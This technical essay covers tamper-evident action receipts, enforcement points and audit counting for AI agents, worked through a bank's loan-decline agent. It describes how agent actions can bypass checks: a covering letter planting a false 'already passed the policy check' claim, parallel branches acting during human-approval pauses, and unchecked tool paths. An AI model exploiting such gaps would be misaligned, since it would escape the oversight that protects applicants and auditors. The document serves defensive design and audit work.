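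Bindschaedler and colleagues record the model's proposed action rather than its written reasoning. The reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy concerns, and the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The receipt can't show what happened after the check, because the bank signs it before the decline takes effect. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, requires receipts to include the outcome. Bindschaedler and colleagues use separate fields for the proposed action, the command that ran and its effects. The bank could separate decision from execution, as Abak does, by writing a second record with the same action identifier when the letter goes out.

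Authority may be the hardest field to fill. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to other software. If the bank's credit agent and marketing agent share a key, the record can identify the key but not the agent that used it.

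Finally, the same fact may appear in both the receipt and the log entry behind it, and the two copies can differ. Zhou prepared 13 test cases, all with valid signatures, and CATP's verifier handled eight correctly. In the other five, it accepted receipts that contradicted their log entries, including one that recorded a different decision. Once the verifier compared every copied field, it handled all 13 correctly. An auditor who checked only the signature could accept a receipt for "allow decline" when the log entry shows a refusal.

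### What to store and what only to hash

Several of these fields contain personal data, which people have rights to correct and delete under Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR. National Law Review's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) describes how these rights conflict with blockchains, which are shared databases designed to prevent changes to past entries. This design also makes it hard to satisfy the GDPR's principles of data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) and storage limitation (keeping data no longer than necessary). A tamper-evident log at a single bank has the same problems.

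The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines' discussion of hashes is useful for any log that the bank cannot edit, not only a blockchain.

Personal data usually go in a separate store, and the log holds only their hashes. *Notarized Agents* (2026) does this with the inputs and outputs of each action, partly to keep receipts small and partly to limit what a reader can reconstruct from them.

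However, a plain hash does not hide a value that someone can guess. People aged 18 to 100 have only about 30,000 possible birth dates, so anyone who sees the hash of a birth date can hash them all on an ordinary computer in less than a second and find the match. Income in whole euros is just as easy to find. A reader who knows the application number can also guess the decline instruction, because loans from €1,000 to €50,000 in steps of €100, with ten possible terms, give only 4,910 combinations.

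A salt, which is a random value that the software adds to the data before computing the hash, prevents this. The reader would then have to guess the salt as well as the date, and a 128-bit salt has more than 10^38 possible values. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses this method for signed documents whose holder wants to reveal only some of the contents. In one of its examples, the signed document contains a hash in place of the birth date 1 January 1940. To reveal the date, the holder sends it with its salt, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks that it appears in the document. The example also includes decoy hashes so the recipient can't tell how many facts remain hidden.

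The bank needs a new salt for each value. If it used the same salt for every value, anyone who learned that salt could go back to guessing the values. Equal values would also have equal hashes, which could reveal that two applications came from people with the same birth date. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the EDPB says in its guidelines that hashes without a salt or secret key are generally insufficient and that the salt should stay in confidential storage away from the blockchain.

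For application 20931, the bank could divide the data as follows:

- **Readable in the receipt:** the action identifier, policy version, result, reason code, time, agent and link to the previous receipt. The identifier should be a number with no meaning outside the bank, and the reason should be a code, because free text tends to collect personal details.
- **In the receipt only as salted hashes:** the decline instruction and the applicant's income and debt figures.
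- **In a separate encrypted store:** the instruction and figures themselves, with their salts.
- **In neither place:** data that the check did not use, such as the individual purchases on the applicant's bank statement.

The bank can connect each hash to the applicant as long as it has the salts and the figures, so the hashes don't make the receipt anonymous. The bank should treat the receipt as personal data and restrict access to it.

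### What happens after deletion

Deletion is simplest if the bank can erase the figures and their salts from the separate store. The receipt remains in the log, and its signature and link to the previous receipt still verify. The auditor can still establish that the bank recorded a check of application 20931 under version 7.2, with the result "allow decline", but nobody can run the check again or confirm which income it used. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit when stored content is lost by accident and no copy exists, since the remaining hash proves that a record existed but cannot restore it.

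The bank should therefore delete the applicants' figures only after its retention duties end. The GDPR allows the bank to refuse earlier deletion requests where EU or national law requires it to keep the data. If an auditor reruns a sample of checks before the deletion date and signs the results, the bank can keep those results after deleting the figures, although later auditors will have to trust the first one.

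Correction is easier because the bank can leave the old receipt unchanged. If the applicant actually earned €3,400, the bank can add a new record with the right figure. The old receipt still accurately records what the check used, and it may help the applicant prove that the bank based its decision on the wrong income.

Backups make it difficult to erase every copy, so some designs encrypt the data and destroy the key instead. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software computes a key for each batch of events from one master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. This lets the bank give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. It also makes deletion harder, because the software can recompute a destroyed event key while the batch key exists, and a destroyed batch key while the master secret exists. If the bank wants to delete individual applicants'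 data, it would do better to give each applicant an independent random key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the EDPB's guidelines also raise the concern that data without a key stay unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, which matters if the log is permanent. The rules may become clearer, since the EDPB has opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines (Gornitzky, *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI*, 2026).

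### Whether richer records are trivial or too costly

Janssen acknowledges that his criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain legal categories and relations. Draft formats for agent receipts suggest that many records might not. Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) proposes a receipt with the decision maker, the tool, the policy result and the time. Gomes Marques's *Compliance Receipts Profile* (2026) requires a hash of the policy, a reason for each refusal and a link to the previous record, all optional in the format it extends. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lets the issuer choose whether to record the policy, so a company could issue valid receipts that never show which policy applied. These are individual proposals, though, and reveal little about the logs companies actually keep.

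Janssen has planned an experiment to test this. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as audit and data protection would answer the four questions about the same cases. One panel would get a bare log, the second would also get links showing where data came from, and the third would get the legal categories as well. Participants could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on the questions about relations, Janssen would count the criterion as false or trivial. He had not recruited anyone when he published the plan in July 2026, and he does not appear to have published results since. Even a clear result would not fully answer the objection, because it would show whether people need the missing facts, and only a survey of real logs could show how often those facts are missing.

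Full records need little storage or computing time. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues on simulated agents, a plain log entry took 272 bytes and about 20 millionths of a second to write, while a full record took 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second. At 512 bytes each, records of the bank's 41,200 monthly decisions would fill about 21 megabytes. Zhou measured a much longer delay of about 85 thousandths of a second per action, which included applying the policy and waiting for the disk. At that rate, the bank would need about an hour of computer time a month.

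Richer records can also save an investigator's time. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field in the richer records returned only the relevant entry. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers designed both the failures and the searches and compared their system with a plain log rather than an established audit product.

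Most of the expense is likely to be staff time. Staff have to decide which data count as protected, give each agent an identity, keep old versions of every register and correct the labels when the law changes. That work grows with the number of action types, not the number of applications.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that oversight of agents requires a record for each consequential action, linking the action, the agent, the decision and the evidence behind it. The post also promotes an open-source tool for this. Remy Wehrung replied that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every keystroke, and that permanently checking every step could make agents useless. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that banks already score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to people.

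The bank needs a full receipt for every application it declines, because the applicant may contest the decision. When the agent requests a credit report, it sends personal data to another company, so that record needs categories for the data and the recipient. An ordinary log entry is enough when the agent only converts a date to another format.

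## Making sure no action escapes the check or the count

A receipt is evidence only about an action that reached the check. If the bank's log covered 99% of March's 41,200 decisions, it would be missing the decisions for 412 applicants. The bank couldn't assume these were typical, because a decision that misses the check has often taken an unusual route, such as a retry after a crash or a correction by an administrator. The bank therefore needs a design that prevents unchecked decisions from taking effect, and a count that would reveal any that took effect anyway.

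### The reference monitor

The standard model for such a check is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the reference monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. One of them might write a program to read files above their clearance. A reference monitor compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

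- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement supports the other two, because without complete testing nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly and runs every time.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when the program needed to read or write data elsewhere, the operating system did so on its behalf, mostly with that confinement switched off. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and testers had already broken into it.

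At the bank, the requirement that the monitor always run covers retries, overnight jobs and corrections by support staff. Anderson allowed a program to skip the monitor only if that program was treated as part of the security mechanism, so it must itself be tamper-proof and fully testable. A support tool that can change a loan decision directly therefore needs as much scrutiny as the policy check. The size requirement favours simple rules. Comparing an applicant's debt payments with 40% of income takes a few lines of code, whereas nobody can test a language model on every application it might receive.

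An instruction in the agent's prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, so the text can override the rule. For example, an applicant could write "this case has already passed the policy check" in a covering letter. Moving the check outside the model solves this problem, but the check must still cover every way the agent can cause an effect.

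Whether a check covers every action has to be measured. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks agents' actions. The first version of the paper stated that the check covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son later rebuilt the test, counted 59 paths, found six that reached resources without a check, and withdrew the original figure.

### Inside the agent, in a proxy or at the receiving system

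According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), where a control is enforced determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. The bank has three main choices for where to enforce a control.

The bank could put the check inside the agent's own program, where the check can read the full request and its context. But the check then depends on the program it is supposed to restrain. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch took effect while the person was still deciding. At the bank, the agent could send a decline letter while a reviewer was still deciding whether to approve the decline. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, a parallel action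 took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This did not happen in ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models changed records one at a time, so a bank could run such an agent for months without noticing the fault.

A proxy is a separate program that relays requests between the agent and other systems. The agent can't rewrite a check that runs there, but the proxy can check only the requests sent through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) had an agent harness perform 15 fixed actions and compared the control's records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and networks. With checks in both the harness and a proxy, the control checked all seven requests to tools. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked.

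A control in the kernel checked seven of those eight actions but missed all seven tool requests. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 in this test. However, a kernel control works from file names and network addresses, so it could stop the agent from contacting the loan system directly but could not check whether a decline complied with the affordability rule.

Even a check that receives a request can mishandle it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent the same test cases through four placements of one policy check: inside the agent's program, in a gateway to its tools, in a network proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent calls before it acts. In 1,865 comparisons, every placement that could carry a case gave the same decision and left a matching record, except for a fault in the hook. When a request contained a very large whole number, the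 hook skipped the policy check. Depending on a setting, it then either refused the action without recording a decision or did not stop it and recorded the event only by adding one to a counter. Testing with 1,360 computer-generated cases revealed the fault, which Shaw's hand-written tests had missed.

Shaw tested only his own product, on one laptop. The median delay ranged from 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's program to 91.8 milliseconds in the tool gateway. At the bank's volume, the difference is too small to affect the choice.

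The third option is to check at the receiving system, which for the bank is the loan system that makes a decision official. Every decision has to arrive there, whichever route it took. The loan system can reject any decision that lacks proof of a successful check, so it does not need to contain the whole lending policy.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a form this proof could take. After a successful check, the enforcement point can issue a grant that covers one exact action and works once. The receiving system checks the grant again when the agent presents it. If the bank issued a grant to decline application 20931 and then withdrew the agent's authority, the loan system would refuse to carry out the decline. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. Their prototype kept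 its grants in the memory of a single program, and they state that the specification cannot ensure that there is no other way to produce the action's effect.

### Giving the credential only to the enforcement point

The strongest way to keep the agent from bypassing the check is to give the enforcement point the only credential (a secret such as a password or signing key) that the loan system accepts. The agent proposes a decision, and the enforcement point checks it and submits it. If a programmer forgets to connect a new feature of the agent to the check, that feature cannot decline any applicant.

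Khan describes the same benefit of network restrictions. When developers have to attach the check to each tool by hand, a forgotten tool runs unchecked and nobody notices. If the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the check, the forgotten tool produces an error the first time it runs.

The difficult part is making sure that no other credential can create or change a loan decision. The bank should list every account and key that can, including those of the 12 reviewers, database administrators, overnight jobs and the software company's support staff. Reviewers can submit their decisions through the enforcement point too. The bank may need a second credential for emergencies. It can keep this credential sealed, and any use should trigger an alert outside the team that holds it. An auditor can test this by trying to submit a decline with the agent's own credential and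 confirming that the loan system refuses it.

### Two designs and their assumptions

Two designs from 2026 build on this separation between proposing an action and carrying it out.

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, the agent acts as a courier for evidence. It submits a proposed action to a central hub, which replies with a random identifier and a list of required evidence. The agent then collects a signed statement from each independent source. For application 20931, a credit bureau could sign the applicant's monthly debt payments of €1,080, and a payroll service could sign the income of €2,400. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for another applicant or present it a month later.

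The hub verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that no statement is missing, and applies a fixed policy that refuses the action unless every condition holds. If the action passes, the hub either performs it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Having the hub perform the action suits the bank better, because if the hub only grants permission, its log shows that the agent was allowed to decline the application but not whether it did.

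In this design, the payroll service's signature is evidence that the income figure itself was right, which a receipt alone doesn't provide. The hub also keeps the original statements, so a bank that runs its own hub could not easily invent evidence for a decision, though it could still leave a decision out of the log.

There is little evidence that the design works. The paper presents a proof of concept and two worked examples, on releasing software and prescribing medicines, but no measurements. The design depends on sources being honest and keeping their keys safe, and it covers only the actions the organisation has designated. A fact can also change between the source's check and the action. A short expiry time shortens that interval but does not eliminate it.

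Rhodes and Kang propose a scheme with three parts. A contract states who authorised the work, what the agent may do, which policy applies and for how long. A trace is a signed, linked record of what happened. A replay context stores the software versions and outside inputs that someone would need to run the work again. A validator then checks five properties:

1. The work began with a valid authorisation under the contract.
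2. Each action with an effect had its own permission, and stayed within it.
3. Nothing took effect after a refusal.
4. The signatures and links in the trace are intact.
5. The stored inputs match those that the trace lists.

If all five hold, the system can issue a signed certificate for the work.

The scheme gives separate components the jobs of proposing, permitting, performing and recording an action. Rhodes and Kang prove that every action within the system's declared boundary has a record if four conditions hold. First, only the component that performs actions, which they call the effector, has credentials that can make a lasting change. Second, no other credential can make one. Third, the effector must receive a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts. Fourth, nobody has compromised the recorder's key. Under these conditions, every change has to go through the effector,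 which cannot act without an acknowledgement that only the recorder can produce.

They also limit the probability that an execution passes validation although the system broke one of its guarantees:

P ≤ c + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here c is the chance that someone forges a signature or finds two inputs with the same hash, which cryptography makes negligible. The other terms are the probabilities that an action took effect without entering the trace (ε_tc), that an unlisted input influenced the result (ε_dep), and that the recorder's clock ran backwards (ε_clock). Cryptography does not reduce these three, which depend on how well the organisation manages its credentials, software and clocks. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them.

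In tests on a single computer, the scheme added about 2.7 milliseconds to each piece of work. The tests also included faulty traces, some containing actions that had bypassed the permission step and others altered afterwards. The validator rejected every faulty trace in 10,000 trials of each kind and accepted every unmodified one. But the bypassing actions were recorded in the trace, so the validator could detect that they lacked permission. It could not have detected an action that was missing from the trace, so the value of ε_tc has to come from a comparison with some other record.

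### When the check is unavailable

The policy check will eventually crash or lose its connection. A system that fails closed then stops the agent from acting until the check returns, while one that fails open lets the agent continue without it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantees, and recommends spare capacity, health monitoring and time limits after which the system blocks the action.

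This rule is reasonable for consumer credit, since a two-hour outage would delay only about 115 applications. Failing closed is harder to defend where delay causes the harm. A hospital would not want a faulty logging database to silence an alarm about a patient's breathing. An organisation that chooses to fail open should do so beforehand for each type of action, and record who accepted the risk. It should also check the default settings, because the product that Shaw tested failed open by default, even for agents whose policy was supposed to be binding.

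A system that fails closed has to block an action when it cannot record the decision, as well as when it cannot run the check. The system in *No Decision Without a Record*, another study of the same product, saves each decision to its log before it answers the agent, and returns an error if it cannot save the decision. The study caused 13 kinds of fault, such as a database crash and a full disk, and compared the log with a separate list of the answers the requesting program received. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that the program received was in the log. When the database was set to confirm entries before writing them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions that the program had received over five runs, and the log's hash chain still verified each time. The tests covered accidental faults on a single laptop, but not a power cut or a dishonest operator.

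An outage can also cause the log to record decisions that never took effect. In the same tests, the log included 4,548 answers that arrived after the two-second limit, when the requesting program would normally have given up, and 287 that never arrived. At the bank, such a receipt would read "allow decline" for an applicant the bank had not declined.

For each outage, the bank should record the start and end times, the cause, and the identifier of each application the system refused to process, so that an auditor can account for every application that arrived during the outage. The requesting program has to record these refusals itself, because an overloaded check may turn requests away without writing anything. When the check is running again, the agent can retry, and the new receipt should carry the same application number and the words "second attempt".

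If the system fails open, each unchecked action needs its own marker. In *No Decision Without a Record*, the requesting program saves a marker to disk before it lets the action proceed. This works less well when the check is slow than when it has failed completely. In 65 cases the program timed out, saved a marker and let the action proceed, and the check then recorded a decision for the same action, so the log showed the action as both checked and unchecked. The study suggests linking the marker to the abandoned decision so that an auditor can see that they refer to the same action.

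The bank should also look for unnoticed outages. Before each test, Toyoda and colleagues sent an action that the policy had to refuse, and began only after the refusal appeared in the records. The bank could do the same every hour with a dummy application. Each recorded refusal would show that the check was working and recording at that moment, and if one was missing, the bank would know which hour to investigate.

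### Counting decisions against receipts

None of these designs can show from its own log that no decision bypassed it. To show that, the bank needs an independent ledger, meaning a record of the same decisions kept for another purpose. The bank's loan system is a good candidate because it creates an entry whenever a decision takes effect.

Suppose the loan system lists 41,200 decisions for March and the log holds 41,163 receipts. The totals differ by 37, but more than 37 decisions could lack receipts. The difference would be the same if 50 decisions had no receipt and 13 receipts belonged to declines that never took effect. The bank should therefore match the two lists by application number and attempt. It should also compare the outcomes, since a receipt that reads "refer to a person" does not support a decline. Suppose the bank finds that each receipt matches a separate decision and that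 37 decisions have no receipt.

The log is then 99.91% complete, and the claim that every decision has a receipt is false. The 37 may be unchecked decisions or only lost receipts, and staff can narrow this down in several ways:

- **Dates.** The loan system may have dated a decision 31 March and the log may have dated its receipt 1 April.
- **Outages.** The times may fall within a recorded outage, with a marker for each application.
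- **Credentials.** The loan system should record which credential submitted each decision. If it was the enforcement point's, a lost receipt is the likelier explanation. Any other credential means that the decision bypassed the check.

If none of this accounts for the 37, the bank has to report them as unexplained. It can run the check on them now and correct any wrong decisions, which helps the applicants but does not prove that a check ran in March. The count also provides the estimate of ε_tc that Rhodes and Kang's formula lacks. If all 37 took effect without a record, ε_tc for March was about 0.09%.

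The comparison is reliable only if the ledger is independent of the enforcement point. If the enforcement point writes both the receipt and the ledger entry, a decision that bypasses it will be missing from both. The loan system should therefore create its own entry when the decision takes effect. An auditor who doubts the bank's honesty also needs an outside count, such as the number of decision letters the bank's printing firm has billed for.

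### What a sample can and cannot find

Auditors often test a sample instead of the whole list. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the 41,200 ledger entries at random and looks for the receipt of each. If k of N decisions lack a receipt, the chance that a sample of n finds at least one of them is

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

With k = 37 and N = 41,200, a single pick misses all 37 with a probability of about 0.9991. All 300 picks miss them with a probability of 0.9991^300, or about 0.76. The auditor therefore has only a 24% chance of finding even one. (The formula assumes that the auditor could pick the same entry twice, which makes almost no difference here.)

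A sample with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1% of decisions lacked receipts, a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 4.9% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit. For the bank, a 1% failure rate would still be about 410 applicants a month.

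| Ledger entries sampled | Chance of finding at least one of the 37 | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 4.9%, or about 2,010 decisions |
| 300 | 24% | 1.0%, or about 410 decisions |
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.3%, or about 120 decisions |
| 3,300 | 95% | 0.09%, or about 37 decisions |

If both lists are available, a computer can match all 41,200 entries in seconds, so the auditor has little reason to sample for missing receipts. Sampling is more useful for work that needs a person, such as comparing the income on a receipt with the applicant's payslip. The auditor should examine all 37 unmatched decisions, take a random sample of the rest, and add cases from outages and manual corrections, where failures are more likely.

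The auditor must draw the sample from the ledger, because a decision without a receipt could never be selected from the log. If half the month's decisions were missing from the bank's log, an auditor who drew 300 entries from it would still find 300 receipts. Sampling from the log instead tests whether each receipt belongs to a decision that took effect. The auditor should also choose the entries after the bank has handed over a fixed copy of the ledger, so that the bank cannot prepare the selected files.

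### Where no independent ledger exists

Some actions leave no record outside the log. If the agent reads an applicant's file and does nothing with it, no letter goes out and no money moves. Zhao proved that it is impossible to tell from the log alone whether every such access was recorded.

The best remedy is to start keeping a second record before the period for which the bank will have to prove its controls ran. The system that stores applicants' files could log each access, or the bank could install a sensor outside the agent, as Toyoda and colleagues did. If the auditor has to guard against tampering by the bank as well as against faults, another organisation should hold the log.

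A partial ledger can also help estimate the failure rate. Suppose 2,000 applicants called the bank in March about their decisions, and the call centre noted each application number. If ten of those decisions have no receipt, the estimated failure rate is 0.5%. This estimate holds for the other applicants only if callers were as likely as everyone else to lack a receipt. That is doubtful if the fault that lost the receipts also delayed decision letters, because the delay could have prompted those applicants to call.

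If a past month has neither kind of ledger, the auditor can only test the system as it works now, for example by submitting unannounced test applications. If all 300 test applications produce receipts, the auditor can apply the 1% limit to applications that take the same route through the same version of the system, but not to the untested support tool or to March. The bank can show that its March receipts are sound, but it should not describe them as a record of every action.

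## Making later changes to the log detectable

Suppose a count on 1 April shows that every decision in March has a receipt. If the supervisor asks for those receipts in September, the bank must also show that nobody has changed, removed or reordered them since the count. Hash chains and Merkle trees make such changes detectable if someone outside the bank holds a hash from before the change.

### A hash chain worked by hand

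A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, which is too much to calculate by hand, but a two-digit toy version works the same way. It combines two values by multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, adding the products, and keeping the last two digits.

Suppose the receipts for applications 20929 to 20932 have the content hashes 17, 43, 26 and 58. In a hash chain, the software computes each receipt's chain value by combining the previous receipt's chain value with the new receipt's content hash. The first receipt has no predecessor, so the software starts from 0.

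| Application | Content hash | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20929 | 17 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 17 = 51 | 51 |
| 20930 | 43 | 7 × 51 + 3 × 43 = 486 | 86 |
| 20931 | 26 | 7 × 86 + 3 × 26 = 680 | 80 |
| 20932 | 58 | 7 × 80 + 3 × 58 = 734 | 34 |

Suppose an employee changes the reason code on the receipt for 20931, and its content hash becomes 61. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 7 × 86 + 3 × 61 = 785, whose last two digits are 85, but the log contains 80. The employee can hide the change by writing 85 into the log and recalculating the last value, which becomes 69. The altered log is then as consistent as the original, and only someone who kept the old last value, 34, can detect the change.

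A secret key makes this harder for an employee who doesn't have it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that combines a hash chain with a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine starts with a key it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the key to compute an authentication code (a checksum that only a keyholder can produce) over the latest chain value. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine after receipt 30,000 finds the current key but can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they can't forge codes for receipts already written.

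*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) shows that an auditor who checks only the chain and the last code can accept an altered log. Suppose the intruder alters receipt 29,000 before the trusted machine has a copy, recalculates the chain from there, and uses the current key to make valid codes from receipt 30,001 onwards. The codes on receipts 29,000 to 30,000 no longer match, but the last code does. The auditor therefore has to check every code.

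The scheme does not protect entries written after the intruder takes over. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey warned that such logs work only if the machine is "honest when the logs are written". The bank can do more than an intruder because it had the first key, so it can recalculate every code in the log.

### A Merkle tree of the same four receipts

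A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another:

1. The first two content hashes give 7 × 17 + 3 × 43 = 248, or 48.
2. The other two give 7 × 26 + 3 × 58 = 356, or 56.
3. Those two results give 7 × 48 + 3 × 56 = 504, or 04.

The last value is the root, which depends on all four receipts. An auditor who holds the root can check one receipt without seeing the others. For application 20931, the bank sends the receipt and two hashes, 58 and 48, with their positions in the tree. These two hashes are an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the receipt to get 26, combines it with 58 to get 56, and combines 48 with 56 to get 04, which matches the root. The altered receipt hashes to 61, which would lead to 39 instead of 04.

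Doubling the number of receipts adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The bank's 41,200 monthly receipts fall between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536), so a proof needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) implements a log of this kind for AI agents' actions and measures proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

A tree saves more space over a hash chain as the log grows. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) report that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. One month of the bank's receipts needs at most 1.3 megabytes of hashes with a chain, so either method would do. After ten years, the bank would have about 4.9 million receipts, and a proof could require about 158 megabytes with a chain but still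 only 736 bytes with a tree.

A real tree, unlike the toy version, must hash receipts differently from pairs of hashes. Otherwise, someone could present a pair of hashes as if it were a receipt. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) prevents this by adding one fixed byte before each record and a different fixed byte before each pair, then hashing the result.

### Proving that a newer log extends an older one

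The bank's root changes with every new receipt. An auditor with Monday's root and Friday's root needs to know whether Friday's log still contains everything in Monday's. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that whoever runs a log can sign roots that each belong to a valid tree but contradict one another about past entries. With a hash chain, the auditor would have to check every entry between the two dates. Crosby and Wallach designed a shorter proof, which also works with the four receipts.

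Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had only three receipts. The third receipt had no partner, so the software combined its hash directly with 48, which gave 7 × 48 + 3 × 26 = 414, or 14. The log now has four receipts and the root 04. The bank sends the auditor three hashes: 48, 26 and 58. The auditor recalculates the old root, 14, from 48 and 26, and the new root, 04, from all three. Because the same 48 and 26 went into both roots, the first three receipts have not changed. A cheat could easily find other numbers that fit the toy hash, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256. This consistency proof needs at most 17 hashes for a log of 41,200 receipts.

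Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree in public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. Companies that issue certificates submit them to these logs, and the owner of a web address can search for any that nobody at the organisation requested. This makes it hard to issue a wrong certificate secretly, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued.

Crosby and Wallach also found a way to delete old entries without letting the deletion of other entries go unnoticed, which is useful to a bank with a duty to erase personal data. Each point in the tree carries a summary of the records below it, such as the latest date on which any of their retention periods ends, and the hash covers this summary. If the bank deletes a whole branch in April 2033, it keeps the branch's hash and summary, so the auditor can see that every record in it had expired by 31 March. The auditor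 has to check the summaries against the records before the bank deletes them.

### What the holder of the key can still do

None of these proofs prevents the bank, which holds the signing key, from writing a false receipt, and the tree preserves a false receipt as securely as a true one.

The bank can also cut off the end of the log. If it deletes the last receipt, for 20932, the remaining chain ends in 80 and is still valid. Ma and Tsudik propose merging the signatures on all entries into one that covers the whole log, and erasing the separate ones. To remove the last receipt undetected, an intruder would need the merged signature from before that receipt was added, which the machine has erased. This works against an intruder who arrives later, but not against the bank, which could save a copy of the merged signature at every step.

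Finally, the bank can keep two logs. It might show the supervisor one recording that it declined application 20931 because of the applicant's debts, and show the applicant's lawyer another recording a different reason. Each log has its own root, and every proof within it is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator of a certificate log could do the same, and that without further safeguards its users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. The supervisor and the lawyer can detect the deception by comparing roots.

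Such comparisons have to happen regularly. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", because changes to a log go undetected if nobody examines it. Their design assumes at least one auditor whom the log's operator can't corrupt. Zhang's log has the same limit, because someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree.

### Giving the latest root to outsiders

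A witness is a party outside the bank's control that keeps the latest root it has approved. When the bank produces a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness signs the new root only if the proof is valid. If auditors accept only roots with this signature, the bank can't rewrite old receipts or show people different logs without the witness's help. The witness needs to store only a root and the number of receipts, so it learns nothing about the applicants. It also can't tell whether a receipt is true. Using two or three witnesses makes collusion harder if auditors require all their signatures.

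The number of receipts shows whether the log has been shortened. If the witness signed a root for 41,200 receipts on 31 March, the bank can't later present 41,150 receipts as the whole month's log.

Receipts newer than the last witnessed root remain unprotected. The bank makes about 55 decisions an hour, so if it sends the witness a root every hour, it could still rewrite or drop up to about 55 receipts without detection. With a daily root, that rises to about 1,330. Hourly roots would require only 744 witness signatures in March, so the shorter interval is clearly better.

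Applicants can act as witnesses too. When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen it can later request an inclusion proof. If the log's operator can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that the log has failed. The bank could similarly print a signed hash of the receipt on each decline letter. Few applicants would use it, but the bank couldn't predict which ones would.

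Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines also record one another's latest hashes in their own logs. If two banks did this every day, neither could rewrite an old entry without contradicting a hash in the other's log. The banks could still agree to rewrite both logs, so the exchange is more convincing between organisations that don't depend on each other.

A trusted timestamp is a simpler service in which the bank sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. This shows that the data existed no later than that time, so the bank can't write a receipt in July and date it March. However, the authority signs any hash it receives without checking whether one root extends another. The bank could have two contradictory roots timestamped on the same afternoon and later present whichever suited it.

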